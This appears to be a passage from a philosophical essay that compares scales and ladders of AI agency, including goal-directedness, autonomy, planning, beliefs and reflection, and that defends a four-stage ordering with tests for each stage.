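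*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) rates a system separately in several domains, using the same five ordered levels in each, from "Responsive" to "Sovereign". For goal formation, a system at the third level adapts its sub-goals to a task someone has given it, and one at the fourth pursues long-term objectives of its own. For self-awareness, a system must reflect on its own thinking to reach the fourth level and have full introspective access to its own architecture to reach the fifth.

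Nothing ensures that the levels correspond across domains, even though they have the same names in each. A language-model agent might reflect on its own reasoning and still only carry out the tasks it receives. An ordinary adult is at the top level of goal formation because she can define her own purpose in life and refuse a task that conflicts with it. But she cannot reach the top level of self-awareness, because nobody has full introspective access to their own brain.

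### Verdicts that change with the description

Floridi and Sanders accept that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. If a system's stage of agency also depends on the level of abstraction, the system might change stages whenever someone describes it differently.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, distinguish the user's view of a program from the designer's. They consider a program controlled by a table it cannot modify. A user may think the program has changed its rules, but the designer can see that the table has not changed. They argue that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Even if a program could rewrite its whole table, they would still hold the designer strongly responsible.

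This difference between the two views does little to undermine the ordering of the stages. A user can judge whether a chess program's behaviour is goal-directed, but finding out whether the program compares moves or looks them up requires examining it or running a test designed to tell the two apart. The user who says "it wants to win" and the designer who says "it only looks up moves" are applying different criteria, and both may be right.

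The choice of what to count as the system matters more. A language model, the software that runs its commands, and the two together are three different things to classify. The verdicts in the table apply to the whole program, because neither the model nor the surrounding software could repair a fault alone. Someone who wanted to know whether the model itself has beliefs would have to classify it separately.

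A description of a system's parts may leave out a real agent. List quotes Dennett's remark that people consist of trillions of cells, each a mindless mechanism. A woman may plan to visit her sister even though a description of every cell in her body would not mention the plan. List infers that the mechanical parts of an AI system do not by themselves rule out free will in the system as a whole, and they do not rule out beliefs or goals either. Anyone using the ladder therefore needs to specify which system they are classifying, but this does not make the classification a matter of taste.

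### Whether autonomy and planning need their own rungs

The two criteria do not capture differences in autonomy. According to *Agency in Humans and AI*, driverless taxis would be of little use if passengers had to specify every action, and the cars must sometimes avoid an accident before they could consult anyone. Suppose two taxis have the same route planner, but one waits for a remote operator to approve each manoeuvre. Both would get the same verdicts in every column of the table, but only the taxi that needs no approval could brake in time if a child ran into the road.

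van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, suggests reserving the word "agent" for something that things can be "up to". In an ordinary driverless taxi, the route is up to the car and the destination is not. But if an engineer removed the need for approval from the first taxi, more would be up to it, although it would choose its route exactly as before.

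Autonomy works better as a separate scale than as a stage of agency. A thermostat can run all winter without anyone touching it, while a language-model agent may have to ask permission before every command. If autonomy were a stage above goal-directedness, the thermostat would outrank the language-model agent. Some recent accounts separate the two properties. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists both as properties of agentic systems, along with persistence over time and operation in open environments. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* treats autonomy as one of four dimensions, alongside efficacy, the complexity of a system's goals and the generality of its abilities. Its lowest grade of autonomy is for systems that can act only as someone else dictates.

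A system may also be good at carrying out a task but poor at deciding when there is something to do. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* imagines a personal assistant that detects three things at once: a critical warning from a system at the user's workplace, a burst of messages about a school event, and the fact that the user has not moved for hours. The assistant must decide which of them to mention now, if any. The paper argues that most current systems do not face this problem, because a request, a schedule or an event triggers them.

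The paper first sets a minimum for counting as an agent, then treats the degree and the form of agency separately. The form depends on whether the agent works under somebody's authority. A program that plays games against itself is "autonomous" in this sense, while one that writes code for a developer is "delegated", although the coding program may be capable of much more. If the developer gave up that authority, the coding program's form of agency would change but its abilities would stay the same.

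Planning is closer to the two criteria, but it has no clear place between them. The habit-learning program can learn to pass up a reward for a larger one later. On Dung's account this is minimal planning, although the program lacks goal-directed control. A chess program has goal-directed control, but if its designers built in all its knowledge of what leads to what, it does not plan in his sense. So neither planning nor goal-directed control presupposes the other.

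If planning instead means looking far ahead, it comes in degrees. A program that compares the next two turns and one that compares whole routes both choose by outcome. The second will do better in a maze where the best route looks unpromising at first, but no particular number of steps marks the start of a new kind of agent.

### The best defence of the ladder

Dung prefers a profile, but he provides the first step of a defence of the ladder by claiming that a system must be at least minimally goal-directed to score above zero on any other dimension. This is convincing for planning and intentionality, because a plan must be a plan for something, and a fact counts as a reason for doing something only in relation to a goal. For autonomy and efficacy, the claim is more a decision about how to use the words, since the robot that moves at random does so without help and can knock over a vase.

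AlexNet may represent pandas without having any goals, but it is not a counterexample, because an intentional agent also has to act on what it represents.

Dung regards the other four dimensions as independent of one another, and he requires only minimal goal-directedness for intentionality. A defender of the ladder should go further and argue that acting on beliefs presupposes goal-directed control. Beliefs, in Starzak and Newen's sense, can combine with different motives. A system that acts by combining information about an action's outcome with its current motives is exercising goal-directed control. It might also have beliefs about things it cannot affect, such as distant stars, but those alone would not make it an intentional agent.

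People sometimes act on their beliefs without aiming at a further outcome. A man may keep a promise to a dead friend simply because he made it. This is not a serious problem for the ordering of stages, because he can still choose actions for their results, as he does when he shops. The same is true of someone who acts out of habit.

The order is harder to defend at the lower stages. Suppose the planning program has a map on which left and right are reversed, and it can no longer learn. It compares outcomes and chooses the route that it predicts will lead to food, but it always ends up in an empty corner. It therefore has the higher capacity, goal-directed control, without the lower one, reliably reaching its goal. Judging the lower capacity by what the program would reach with an accurate map would restore the order, but an observer could then no longer place such a program at the lowest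 stage just by watching it.

With this correction, there are four stages: behavioural goal-directedness, goal-directed control, action on beliefs, and reflection on one's reasons. Reflection must come after action on beliefs because a system needs reasons before it can reflect on them. Experimenters can test for the first two stages by introducing disturbances, devaluing outcomes and changing what an action does. They can test for beliefs by checking whether a system uses the same information for new purposes, and for reflection by checking whether the system's behaviour changes when it rejects a reason.

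The boundary between the second and third stages remains vague because information can have any number of uses, which makes the planning program hard to place. But this vagueness does not make the order arbitrary. People can disagree about whether a system has reached the third stage and still agree that the third stage comes after the second.
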